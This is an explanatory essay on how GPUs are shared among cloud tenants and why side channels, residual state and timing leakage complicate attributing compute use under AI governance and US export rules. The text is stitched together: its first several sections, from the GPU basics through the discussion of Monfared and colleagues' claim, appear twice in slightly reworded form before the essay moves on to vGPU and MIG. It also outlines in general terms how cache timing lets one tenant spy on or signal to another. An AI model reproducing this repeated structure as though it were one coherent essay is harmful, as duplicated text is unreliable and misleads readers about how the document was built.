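# Side Channels, Residual State and Timing Leakage in Virtualized GPUs, and the Limits They Set on Attributing Compute Use

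## What it means to know who used a GPU and for what

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers built the first GPUs to draw images. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, so GPUs now do much of the computing behind large AI models, alongside other specialized chips called AI accelerators.

Many people who use GPUs rent them from cloud providers, which can rent one machine, or even one GPU, to several customers (tenants) at once. Providers do this through virtualization, in which software called a hypervisor, with help from the hardware, makes one physical machine look like several separate ones. Attribution means establishing which tenant used a GPU, how much computation that tenant used, and what kind of work it was.

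### Inside a GPU

A program launched on a GPU is called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). The GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads, distributed among its compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Within a compute unit, threads run in batches that execute the same instruction on different data. Newer data-center GPUs also have tensor cores, specialized circuits inside the compute units that multiply small matrices. Tensor cores matter a lot for AI; *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication made up over 90% of a large language model's floating-point operations.

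The data is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A standard H100, the NVIDIA data-center GPU that comes up most often in this literature, has 80 gigabytes of it. Even HBM is slow compared with the arithmetic, so the GPU keeps copies of recently used data in caches, a small one in each compute unit and a larger one that all the units share. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware must translate into physical locations. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations so that the hardware doesn't have to look them up again. Caches and TLBs are small, so new entries replace old ones.

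Tenants who share GPU hardware can leak information to each other. Suppose two tenants' kernels share a cache. One tenant loads some data, waits, and times a second read of it. A fast read means the data was still in the cache. A slow read suggests that the neighbor's data pushed it out, which tells the first tenant something about the neighbor's memory activity without revealing the neighbor's data. This is a side channel, an unintended effect of a computation, such as a delay, from which another party infers something about the computation. If the neighbor cooperates, it can push data out in an agreed pattern, so that slow and fast reads encode ones and zeros. The cache is then a covert channel, a shared resource that two cooperating parties use to pass messages outside the permitted routes. Residual state is a different kind of leak that doesn't depend on timing. It is data or hardware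 state that remains after the work that produced it has stopped or given way to other work, such as numbers that a finished kernel left in memory and nobody erased.

### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer runs a batch of examples through it, measures the error, works backward through the network to compute how each weight should change, applies the changes, and repeats the process with many more batches. When training is spread across many GPUs, they must keep exchanging these computed changes, called gradients. Inference is the use of a finished model, whose weights stay fixed while the GPU computes outputs from inputs. Copies of a deployed model exchange little data with each other. Training and inference rely on the same matrix multiplications and differ mainly in memory use, communication and timing patterns.

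In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues expected that year's largest training runs to be recognizable because they would use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little internet traffic. Smaller workloads are harder to classify. They treat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "enhancement", a separate stage between training and deployment, and reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference, generating outputs to train on afterwards.

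### Who, how much, what kind

Suppose a company rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days. The provider's bill lists the customer's name and 720,000 GPU-hours, but not how those hours were used. They could have gone into one large training run, a dozen small ones, a chatbot with steady traffic, or very little, since tenants also pay for idle GPUs. An engineer with a power meter on the racks but no access to the accounts may see a power trace that looks much like training. From the trace, the engineer can't tell whose training it is or, if two tenants share the racks, how much of the power it used.

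Heim and colleagues describe a separate procedure for each of these unknowns. Identity verification establishes who the customer is. Providers already hold names, payment details and network addresses, but customers can fake much of this, and a determined customer may hide behind a shell company. Heim and colleagues therefore draw on the more thorough checks that banks run on risky clients, which identify the "beneficial owner", the party that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

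Compute accounting establishes how much. The crude version needs only billing data:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak rate of each chip × time × assumed utilization

Here utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the H100's rated dense 16-bit throughput of roughly 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26, so the result depends considerably on the rate used. The finer version replaces the assumed utilization with measurements from the chips, the network or the power supply. Either way, the result is an upper bound on the operations used by any particular workload, because some of them may have gone to other work.

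Workload classification identifies the kind of work a customer ran by comparing readings from the machines with the typical patterns of training, inference and non-AI tasks. Heim and colleagues describe one line of research in which classifiers told ten AI model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. They rightly treat that figure with caution, because the researchers mostly generated the labeled examples themselves, on few hardware configurations, and a 5% error rate could be far too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The result is also little evidence of how well classification works when customers disguise their work. Classification is limited to broad categories. Without access to a customer's code or data, it currently can't determine which dataset the customer trained on or which model they deployed.

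Applying a rule about large training runs requires all three answers about the same workload. This is difficult because a customer can split one run across several accounts or providers so that each handles only a modest job, much as money launderers split a transfer to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

### Five observers

How hard attribution is depends heavily on who is attempting it.

| Observer | What it controls | What it lacks |
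|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Its own code, data and virtual machine | Any direct view of its neighbors |
| Co-resident tenant (another customer on the same hardware) | Its own programs, including ones that time shared caches or memory | The neighbor's identity, unless it learns that some other way |
| Operator (usually the cloud provider) | The host machine, hypervisor, network, power supply and customer accounts | Normally, the tenant's code and data |
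| Chip vendor | The chip's design, its signed firmware and the interfaces for reading it | A view of the chip once a customer has it |
| Outside verifier (a regulator, auditor or treaty inspector) | Only the access that a law or agreement provides | Control of the machine, and perhaps any reason to trust its operator |

The operator is by far the best placed to know who used a GPU and for what. It knows which customer got which machine, and it can read the hardware's telemetry, which is the utilization, memory use, power and clock speed that a chip or its driver reports. An outside verifier can trust these readings only as far as it trusts the operator because, as Monfared and colleagues point out, someone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. They consider several degrees of trust, from a secure host with an untrusted GPU to a case in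 which both may be modified or colluding, and are most concerned with the last.

A treaty between rival states is an even less friendly setting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. They expect it will probably be difficult to classify chip activity from power consumption and similar non-invasive readings. In their version of compute accounting, the data center keeps a register of its chips' activities, and the verifier re-runs some of them in a facility that both sides trust. The data center must then show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a violation. They suggest that physical inspection can often replace such methods where they aren't ready.

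### Why anyone needs the answers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers roughly as they use banks. Two of the roles they propose bear directly on attribution. As record keepers, providers would keep selected information about customers and their usage, so that policymakers could follow trends and investigators could trace an AI system back to its developer after an accident. As verifiers, they would check developers' claims. For example, if a developer declared that it had trained several small models, and the rules treated one big model differently, the provider would compare the declaration with the activity on its machines. The proposal is technically plausible, since six interviews with commercial providers indicated that they often already collect the relevant machine readings to keep their services running well.

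Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 of 2023 as their example of American rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) summarizes a Commerce Department proposal that would have required US cloud providers to identify their customers and report when foreign customers trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The federal duties that took effect in 2026 come from export control instead. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks against unauthorized remote access one of the conditions for certain chip exports to China and Macau.

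A much broader rule followed in November. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside export control, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule sharply narrows that exemption. A supplier now needs a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or other listed countries. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the rule has applied since November 19, 2026, and that data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from that date to get a license.

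All three attribution questions turn up in this rule, in a peculiar form:

- "Who" means the customer's ultimate parent company, including a customer that gets its access through an intermediary. The license requirement also covers remote access that someone else uses to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
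- "How much" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating of what chips can do. At roughly 15,800 units per H100, that is about 760 of them, whether they run flat out or sit idle.
- "What kind" matters mainly for an exception. The rule spares data centers that serve restricted companies only with commercial recommender systems, the tools that rank products or posts for users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a system which generates new content doesn't qualify.

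According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must look into the customers of the data centers they supply, and the Bureau expects them to keep records of the centers' own customer checks. These duties concern paperwork and installed capacity. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a duty to measure what a GPU computed, although it is hard to see how anyone would catch a false claim to the recommender exception without some such measurement. The rule's legal basis may also be weak. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access and has gone ahead even though the bill hasn't become law.

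### The claim under examination

In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues made the strong claim, more or less in passing, that virtualization hides low-level telemetry and introduces side channels, residual state and timing leakage, and that this prevents both attribution of compute use and detection of covert repurposing. Covert repurposing means using accelerators for work other than what the user declared or had permission to do, such as training on GPUs declared for inference. They add that attestation, which is signed evidence of which hardware, firmware or software is running, doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't show how anyone uses the resources. They propose sending the GPU timed puzzles and inferring from the delays how busy it is.

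They cite three works for the claim: *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) by Sankha Baran Dutta and colleagues, and *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) and *NVBleed* (2025), both by Yicheng Zhang and colleagues. All three study attacks in which a program on one GPU spies on, or signals to, a program on another. These studies are good evidence that activity leaks, but they don't by themselves show that nobody can attribute it.

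Inferring from leakage that attribution fails requires a further argument, because a leak releases information, which might make attribution easier. The argument could be that the leaked traces reach the wrong observer (a neighboring tenant instead of a regulator), that they mix several tenants' activity, or that they are too coarse to separate training from inference. All three are plausible but need to be tested empirically.

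Heim and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion about the same industry. They think providers can likely classify large workloads and account for their compute using data they mostly already have. I think the two papers contradict each other less than they seem to.

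## What it means to know who used a GPU and for what

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. Engineers built the first GPUs to draw images. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, so GPUs now do much of the computing for large AI models, alongside other specialized chips called AI accelerators.

Many people who use GPUs rent them from cloud providers, which can rent one machine, or even one GPU, to several customers (tenants) at the same time. Providers do this through virtualization, in which software called a hypervisor, with help from the hardware, makes one physical machine look like several. Attribution means establishing which tenant used a GPU, how much computation that tenant used, and what kind of work it was.

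### Inside a GPU

A program launched on a GPU is called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). The GPU splits a kernel into thousands of threads and distributes them among its compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Within a compute unit, each instruction applies to a batch of threads, each working on its own data. Newer data-center GPUs also have tensor cores, circuits inside the compute units that do little besides multiply small matrices. Tensor cores matter a lot for AI. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication made up over 90% of a large language model's floating-point operations.

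The data sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A standard H100, NVIDIA's data-center GPU of 2022, has 80 gigabytes of it. Reading even this memory is slow compared with doing arithmetic, so the GPU keeps copies of recently used data in caches. Each compute unit has a small cache, and all the compute units share a larger one. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware must translate into physical locations. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations so the hardware doesn't have to look them up again. Caches and TLBs are small, so new entries push out old ones.

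This displacement can leak information. Suppose two tenants' kernels share a cache. One tenant loads some data, waits, and times how long it takes to read the data again. The read is fast if the data is still in the cache, while a slow read suggests that the neighbor's data pushed it out. The tenant can thus learn something about the neighbor's memory activity without reading the neighbor's data. The delay is a side channel, an unintended effect of a computation from which another party infers something about that computation. If the neighbor cooperates, it can push data out in an agreed pattern so that the first tenant can interpret slow and fast reads as ones and zeros. The cache is then a covert channel, a shared resource that two cooperating parties use to pass messages outside the permitted routes.

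Residual state is data or hardware state that remains after the work that produced it has stopped or given way to other work, such as numbers a finished kernel left in memory that nobody erased. Reading it takes no careful timing.

### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer runs a batch of examples through it, measures the error, works backward through the network to compute how each weight should change, applies the changes, and repeats the process with many more batches. When training spans many GPUs, they have to keep exchanging these computed changes, called gradients. During inference, the model is finished and its weights stay fixed, so the GPU only computes outputs from inputs. Copies of a deployed model can run largely independently of each other. Training and inference rely on the same matrix multiplications and differ mainly in memory use, communication and timing.

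In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected the largest training runs of that year to stand out because they would run tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Smaller workloads are harder to classify. The paper classes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a separate stage, "enhancement", between training and deployment, and reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference, generating outputs to train on later.

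### Who, how much, what kind

If a company rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, the provider's bill shows the company's name and 720,000 GPU-hours. It doesn't show whether those hours went into one large training run, a dozen small ones or a chatbot with steady traffic, or whether the GPUs sat mostly idle, since tenants pay for idle GPUs too. An engineer with a power meter on the racks but no access to the accounts may see a power trace that looks a good deal like training. The engineer can't tell from the trace whose training it is or, if two tenants share the racks, how much of the power went into it.

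Heim and colleagues describe a separate procedure for each of these unknowns. Identity verification establishes who the customer is. Providers already hold names, payment details and network addresses, but customers can fake much of this, and a determined customer may hide behind a shell company. For such cases, Heim and colleagues point to the deeper checks that banks run on risky clients, which trace the "beneficial owner", the party that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

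Compute accounting establishes how much. The crude version needs only billing data:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak rate of each chip × time × assumed utilization

Utilization here is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the H100's rated dense 16-bit throughput of roughly 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26, so the result depends considerably on the rate used. The finer version replaces the assumed utilization with measurements from the chips, the network or the power supply. Both versions give only an upper limit on the compute used by any particular workload, because some of the operations may have gone into something else.

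Workload classification tries to identify the kind of work by comparing readings from the machines with the typical patterns of training, inference or non-AI tasks. Heim and colleagues describe one study in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten AI model architectures. They are rightly cautious about that figure, because researchers in this field mostly generated the labeled examples themselves, on few hardware configurations, and a 5% error rate could be far too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The figure also doesn't show how well classifiers work when customers disguise their work. Classification identifies only broad categories, and determining which dataset a customer trained on, or which model it deployed, currently requires looking at the customer's code or data.

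A rule about large training runs needs all three answers about the same workload. These are hard to get because a customer can split one run across several accounts or providers so that each part looks like a modest job, much as money launderers split a transfer to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

### Five observers

How hard attribution is depends heavily on who is attempting it.

| Observer | What it controls | What it lacks |
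|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Its own code, data and virtual machine | Any direct view of its neighbors |
| Co-resident tenant (another customer on the same hardware) | Its own programs, including ones that time shared caches or memory | The neighbor's identity, unless it learns that some other way |
| Operator (usually the cloud provider) | The host machine, hypervisor, network, power supply and customer accounts | Normally, the tenant's code and data |
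| Chip vendor | The chip's design, its signed firmware and the interfaces for reading it | A view of the chip once a customer has it |
| Outside verifier (a regulator, auditor or treaty inspector) | Only the access that a law or agreement provides | Control of the machine, and perhaps any reason to trust its operator |

The operator is by far the best placed to know who used a GPU and for what. It knows which customer got which machine, and it can read the hardware's telemetry, which is the utilization, memory use, power and clock speed that a chip or its driver reports. An outside verifier can trust these readings only as far as it trusts the operator. Monfared and colleagues point out that someone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device. They consider several degrees of trust and focus on the case where an adversary may control both the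 host and the GPU.

Attributing compute use would be hard under a treaty between rival states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a government with ample resources is trying to cheat, and they expect that classifying chip activity from power consumption and similar non-invasive readings will probably be difficult. In their version of compute accounting, the data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and the verifier re-runs some of that work in a facility both sides trust. The data center then has to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours to hide a violation. Where such methods aren't ready, they suggest that physical inspection can often replace them.

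### Why anyone needs the answers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers roughly as they use banks. Two of the roles they propose bear on attribution. As record keepers, providers would keep selected information about customers and their usage, so that policymakers could follow trends and investigators could trace an AI system back to its developer after an accident. As verifiers, they would check customers' claims. For example, if a developer declared that it had trained several small models rather than one large model subject to different rules, the provider would compare that declaration with what its machines did. The proposal seems technically plausible, since six interviews with commercial providers indicated that they often already collect the relevant machine readings to optimize their services.

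The paper's case study of American rules centered on Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. To carry out parts of that order, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their customers and report when foreign customers trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, as Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) describes. The federal duties that took effect in 2026 come from export controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access one of the conditions for exporting certain chips to China and Macau.

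A much broader rule followed in November. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside export control, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule sharply narrows that exemption. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau, China or other listed countries. The rule has applied since November 19, 2026, and data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from then to get a license, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

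All three attribution questions turn up in this rule, in a peculiar form:

- "Who" means the customer's ultimate parent company, even if the customer gets its access through an intermediary. The license requirement also covers remote access that someone else uses to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
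- "How much" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating of what chips can do. At roughly 15,800 units per H100, that is about 760 of them, whether they run flat out or sit idle.
- "What kind" matters mainly for an exception. The rule spares data centers that serve restricted companies only with commercial recommender systems, the tools that rank products or posts for users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

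Exporters must look into the customers of the data centers they supply, and the Bureau expects them to keep records of the centers' own customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in place can also come under the rule if their use changes. These duties concern paperwork and installed capacity, and none of the law firms' summaries mentions a duty to measure what a GPU computed. Without such a measurement, it is hard to see how anyone would catch a false claim to the recommender exception. WilmerHale also finds it unclear whether the Bureau can impose all of the rule, because a bill the Bureau backed to give it authority over remote access hasn't become law.

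### The claim under examination

Monfared and colleagues made a strong claim, more or less in passing, in February 2026. They wrote that virtualization hides low-level telemetry and introduces side channels, residual state and timing leakage, and that this prevents both attribution of compute use and detection of covert repurposing. Covert repurposing means using accelerators for work other than what the user declared or had permission to do, such as training on GPUs declared for inference. In their view, attestation, which is signed evidence of which hardware, firmware or software is running, doesn't solve this because it doesn't reveal how anyone uses the resources. They propose sending the GPU timed puzzles and inferring from the delays how busy it is.

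They cite three works for the claim: *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) by Sankha Baran Dutta and colleagues, and *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) and *NVBleed* (2025), both by Yicheng Zhang and colleagues. All three describe attacks that make activity on one GPU visible from another. The papers support the part of the claim about leakage, but they aren't, by themselves, evidence that nobody can attribute the activity.

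The claim that leakage makes attribution fail needs a further argument, because leaked information might be expected to make attribution easier. The argument could be that the leaked traces reach a neighboring tenant but never a regulator, that they mix several tenants' activity, or that they are too coarse to separate training from inference. Each of these is plausible, but each is an empirical question.

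Heim and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Monfared and colleagues about the same industry. They think providers can likely classify large workloads and account for their compute using data they mostly have already. The two papers probably contradict each other less than it seems. Heim and colleagues assume a cooperative operator and customers who rent accelerators by the thousand, so the division of a single GPU hardly comes up. Monfared and colleagues allow for an operator who lies. Their claim is most plausible when a tenant uses a fraction of one GPU and the verifier has to rely on an operator it doesn't trust, and least plausible when an honest operator is looking at its own largest customers.

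## How one GPU is shared among tenants

Cloud providers share a GPU among tenants in several ways. Some give each tenant the whole chip for a few milliseconds at a time, and others divide the chip into pieces. How hard it is to tell tenants apart depends a good deal on which method the provider uses, but the claim by Monfared and colleagues treats virtualization as a single method.

On an unshared GPU, a program launches a kernel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs. The driver puts the request in a queue that the GPU reads. While the compute units run the kernel, separate circuits called copy engines move data between the GPU's memory and the host's. Each program has a context, which NVIDIA's *Concepts* describes as the program's own memory allocations and address space, and which the GPU can schedule separately from other contexts. The sharing arrangements below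 differ in who controls access to the GPU and how much of the chip a kernel can reach.

### Whole-GPU passthrough

Under passthrough, the hypervisor attaches a physical GPU to one virtual machine. The tenant's driver then sends requests straight to the GPU, with little involvement from the hypervisor until the rental ends. Features of the host's processor make this direct access possible. Belkhiri and Dagenais (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments*, describe the performance as close to that of an unvirtualized GPU. The drawback is that no other customer can use the GPU while the tenant leaves it idle.

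Passthrough makes "who" easy for the operator. Everything the GPU does during the rental belongs to one customer, so the rental record is enough. (The driver that reads the GPU's counters now runs inside the tenant's machine, though, which affects the readings an operator can get.)

### Time slicing and Multi-Process Service

Ordinary time slicing needs no hypervisor. Several programs on one operating system, often in separate containers, send their requests to the same driver. The GPU runs one program's context for a while, saves its state, and switches to the next. Each program can use all the compute units during its turn. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) warns that time slicing does not guarantee isolation, so a demanding program can slow the others.

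Providers can add their own limits. Huawei Cloud's xGPU service shares a GPU among containers. According to the company's *GPU Compute Scheduling Examples*, the service sets the length of the time slices from the maximum number of containers, which is 20 in the examples. xGPU also has a "native" policy that isolates only the containers' memory and leaves the timing to NVIDIA's usual scheduling.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from different programs run at the same time. Up to 48 programs can connect to it, and an administrator can cap the percentage of compute units each can use. NVIDIA notes that the programs still share the scheduling hardware, caches, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. MPS protects each program's memory from the others, but an error in one program can crash the others. NVIDIA designed it for programs that cooperate, such as the parts of one large simulation,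 although people also run unrelated applications under it. It seems a poor choice for customers who don't trust each other.

A newer MPS option called MLOPart adds some separation. On NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems, it makes each GPU appear as two devices, each with 70 of the 148 compute units and its own allocation of memory. But NVIDIA doesn't promise strict isolation of memory or performance between the two.

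If tenants take turns on the GPU, an operator who knows the schedule can in principle attribute each moment of activity to one of them. Under MPS, two tenants' kernels can run at the same moment, so the operator can't use a schedule to separate their activity.

### vGPU and its three schedulers

NVIDIA's vGPU software shares one GPU among several virtual machines by time slicing. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang) describes a manager program in the hypervisor that creates the vGPUs and divides the GPU's memory among them. When a customer rents a virtual machine, the hypervisor attaches a vGPU to it, and the machine's driver treats the vGPU as an ordinary GPU. Each kernel the customer launches waits for that virtual machine's turn, then has all the compute units to itself until the turn ends and the GPU interrupts it, so work from different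 virtual machines never runs at the same time.

Tenants divide the GPU's memory rather than taking turns with it. When the operator creates a vGPU, NVIDIA's software reserves a fixed block of memory for it until the operator destroys the vGPU. An L4, a data-center GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, can hold four vGPUs with 6 gigabytes each. A tenant who needs 7 gigabytes can't take the extra gigabyte from another tenant's block, even if that block is unused.

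The operator chooses among three scheduling policies, which NVIDIA's *vGPU Features* sets out:

- Best effort, the default, goes round the virtual machines in order and skips any that have no work. It guarantees nobody a particular share.
- Equal share gives each running vGPU 1/N of the time, where N is the number of vGPUs running. If a machine has nothing to do during its turn, the GPU sits idle.
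- Fixed share gives each vGPU a constant portion based on its type, whether or not the others are running.

In this example, an L4 is split into four equal vGPUs. Only two tenants, A and B, have work, and each has enough to keep a GPU busy all day. Under equal share scheduling, the GPU time they get also depends on whether the other two virtual machines are idle or switched off.

| Policy | Other two machines on but idle | Other two machines off |
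|---|---|---|
| Best effort | A and B get about 50% each | A and B get about 50% each |
| Equal share | A and B get 25% each; 50% goes unused | A and B get 50% each |
| Fixed share | A and B get 25% each; 50% goes unused | A and B get 25% each; 50% goes unused |

If A then needs the GPU only 10% of the time, B's share can rise to about 90% under best effort. It stays at 50% under equal share with the other machines off, and at 25% under fixed share.

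Under fixed share, each of the four tenants can perform at most a quarter of the GPU's peak rate multiplied by the rental time. Under best effort, any of them may have had nearly the whole GPU at some point, so each tenant's upper limit is a whole GPU. The four limits then add up to four times what the GPU can do, and someone who has only the bill cannot tighten them.

The product's name doesn't always determine the share of GPU time either. The A10, another of NVIDIA's 24-gigabyte GPUs, has a vGPU type called A10-8Q with 8 gigabytes of memory. According to NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs*, fixed share gives each A10-8Q vGPU a third of the GPU's time when all the vGPUs are the same size, but half in an example that mixes sizes.

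### How long a turn lasts

Under equal share and fixed share, the default scheduling frequency is 480 times per second with fewer than eight vGPUs on the GPU and 960 with eight or more, so a turn lasts about 2.1 or 1.0 milliseconds respectively. With four vGPUs running under equal share, a tenant gets the GPU for about 2.1 milliseconds and then waits about 6.3 milliseconds for its next turn.

The operator can set turns from 1 to 30 milliseconds long. Switching is slow on a GPU because it must save the state of its many cores, so NVIDIA recommends long turns for heavy computation. It recommends short turns for graphics programs that must draw 60 frames per second.

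A turn can also overrun. The scheduler keeps a running total of each vGPU's overruns and shortens that vGPU's next turn by the total divided by an averaging factor, 33 by default. In NVIDIA's sample log from a GPU with three vGPUs, one vGPU had accumulated 2.764 milliseconds of overrun. The scheduler therefore took 0.084 milliseconds off the standard turn of 2.083, which left a target of 2.000. The turn overran that target by 0.084 milliseconds and lasted 2.084. The correction and the overrun almost exactly cancelled out, so the real turns stayed close to the nominal length. If that log is typical, the time shares under the two stricter policies are fairly exact over a second or more.

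Even when a tenant gets an exact share of GPU time, the amount of computation it does can vary. The scheduler gives it the same 2.1-millisecond turn whether it multiplies matrices at full speed or waits for data.

A tenant's work is not always tied to one physical GPU. A virtual machine can have up to 16 vGPUs, spread over several physical GPUs. Operators can also move a running virtual machine to another host to make repairs or balance load, along with the contents of its GPU memory and the state of its unfinished work. NVIDIA calls this live migration. An investigator trying to trace one GPU's activity to a tenant would therefore need a record of which virtual machines were on that GPU, and when.

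### SR-IOV, and how AMD and Intel compare

Apart from some older "legacy" types, vGPUs support single-root I/O virtualization (SR-IOV), a feature of PCIe, the standard link between a GPU and its host. With SR-IOV, one GPU appears as a physical function, which the host controls, and several virtual functions. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine a virtual function, which the machine can use as though it were a separate device. SR-IOV gives each tenant a route to the GPU but doesn't determine how the GPU divides its time or caches among tenants.

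AMD's MxGPU, which shares a GPU among virtual machines, also uses SR-IOV. Belkhiri and Dagenais group it with NVIDIA's product because both depend on hardware virtualization features.

Intel's GVT-g does much more of the work in software. A request from a virtual machine first enters a queue for that machine's vGPU. A module in the host's operating system takes it from the queue and passes it to the host's own graphics driver, which sends it to the GPU once any earlier work it depends on has finished. Belkhiri and Dagenais added logging at each of these points and could follow requests from start to finish without installing anything in the virtual machines. Few clouds use GVT-g, so the result has limited practical reach, but it shows that virtualization can leave the operator with a detailed record of which virtual machine sent what to the GPU if the host's software handles every request.

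### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG divides the chip into separate instances. An operator with administrator rights switches the GPU into MIG mode, creates up to seven GPU instances in permitted sizes, and assigns each one to a virtual machine or container. The instance appears to CUDA programs as a separate GPU. A tenant's kernels can run only on the compute units of its own instance. All the instances run at once, so tenants don't have to take turns.

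NVIDIA's A100, the model before the H100, has seven compute slices and eight memory slices in MIG mode. On the 40-gigabyte version, the smallest instance combines one slice of each kind. It has a seventh of the compute units, 5 gigabytes of memory, an eighth of the shared L2 cache and one copy engine.

The separation covers the whole path from the compute units to memory. When a kernel needs data that isn't in the small cache next to it, the request crosses an on-chip network called the crossbar to the L2 cache. If the L2 cache doesn't have the data, a memory controller fetches it over a bus from the memory chips (DRAM). According to NVIDIA (2021), each instance has its own crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and DRAM address buses. A tenant that floods its own cache or uses all of its own memory bandwidth shouldn't slow the others down.

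This separation holds between GPU instances but not inside one. If an operator divides a GPU instance into compute instances and gives them to different tenants, each tenant has its own compute units but shares the GPU instance's memory, cache and copy engines with the others.

Dividing a GPU into instances can also leave some of its compute unused. Two of the A100's 20-gigabyte "3g" instances use all of the memory but only six of the seven compute slices. An auditor who took the whole chip's peak rate as the tenants' upper limit would overstate that limit by about 17%.

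The instances still share the card's power supply and its single PCIe link to the host, which carries data from every instance's copy engines. NVIDIA doesn't list power, clock speed or the host link among the resources that belong to an instance. Although this arrangement isolates tenants from each other best, one power reading for the card covers up to seven tenants working at the same moment, so an outside observer will find it harder to separate their activity than under vGPU, where tenants take turns.

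Operators can combine MIG with vGPU. In the simpler setup, one vGPU occupies a whole MIG instance. On NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 and 4500 Blackwell Server Editions, several vGPUs can take turns within one instance, and the operator can choose a different scheduling policy for each instance. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 48 virtual machines per GPU.

### How well the limits hold

The 2025 benchmark by VG and PS gives some idea of how closely tenants' actual use matches their limits, but only for sharing in software. They tested HAMi-core, which is open source, and BUD-FCSP, which they built themselves. Both systems intercept a program's CUDA calls to enforce quotas on memory and compute. Both ran on a single A100, and the isolation tests used four tenants at a time.

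| Measurement | HAMi-core | BUD-FCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the limit on compute units | 85.4% | 92.7% |
| Slowdown from an aggressive neighbor | 24.3% | 12.1% |
| Fairness index (1 is perfectly even) | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Throughput lost compared with no virtualization | 18.5% | 9.2% |

VG and PS define accuracy as one minus the relative error, so a tenant with a 25% limit under HAMi-core would typically be off by about 3.6 percentage points. The fairness index conceals a larger spread than it seems to. For tenants with throughputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

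J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

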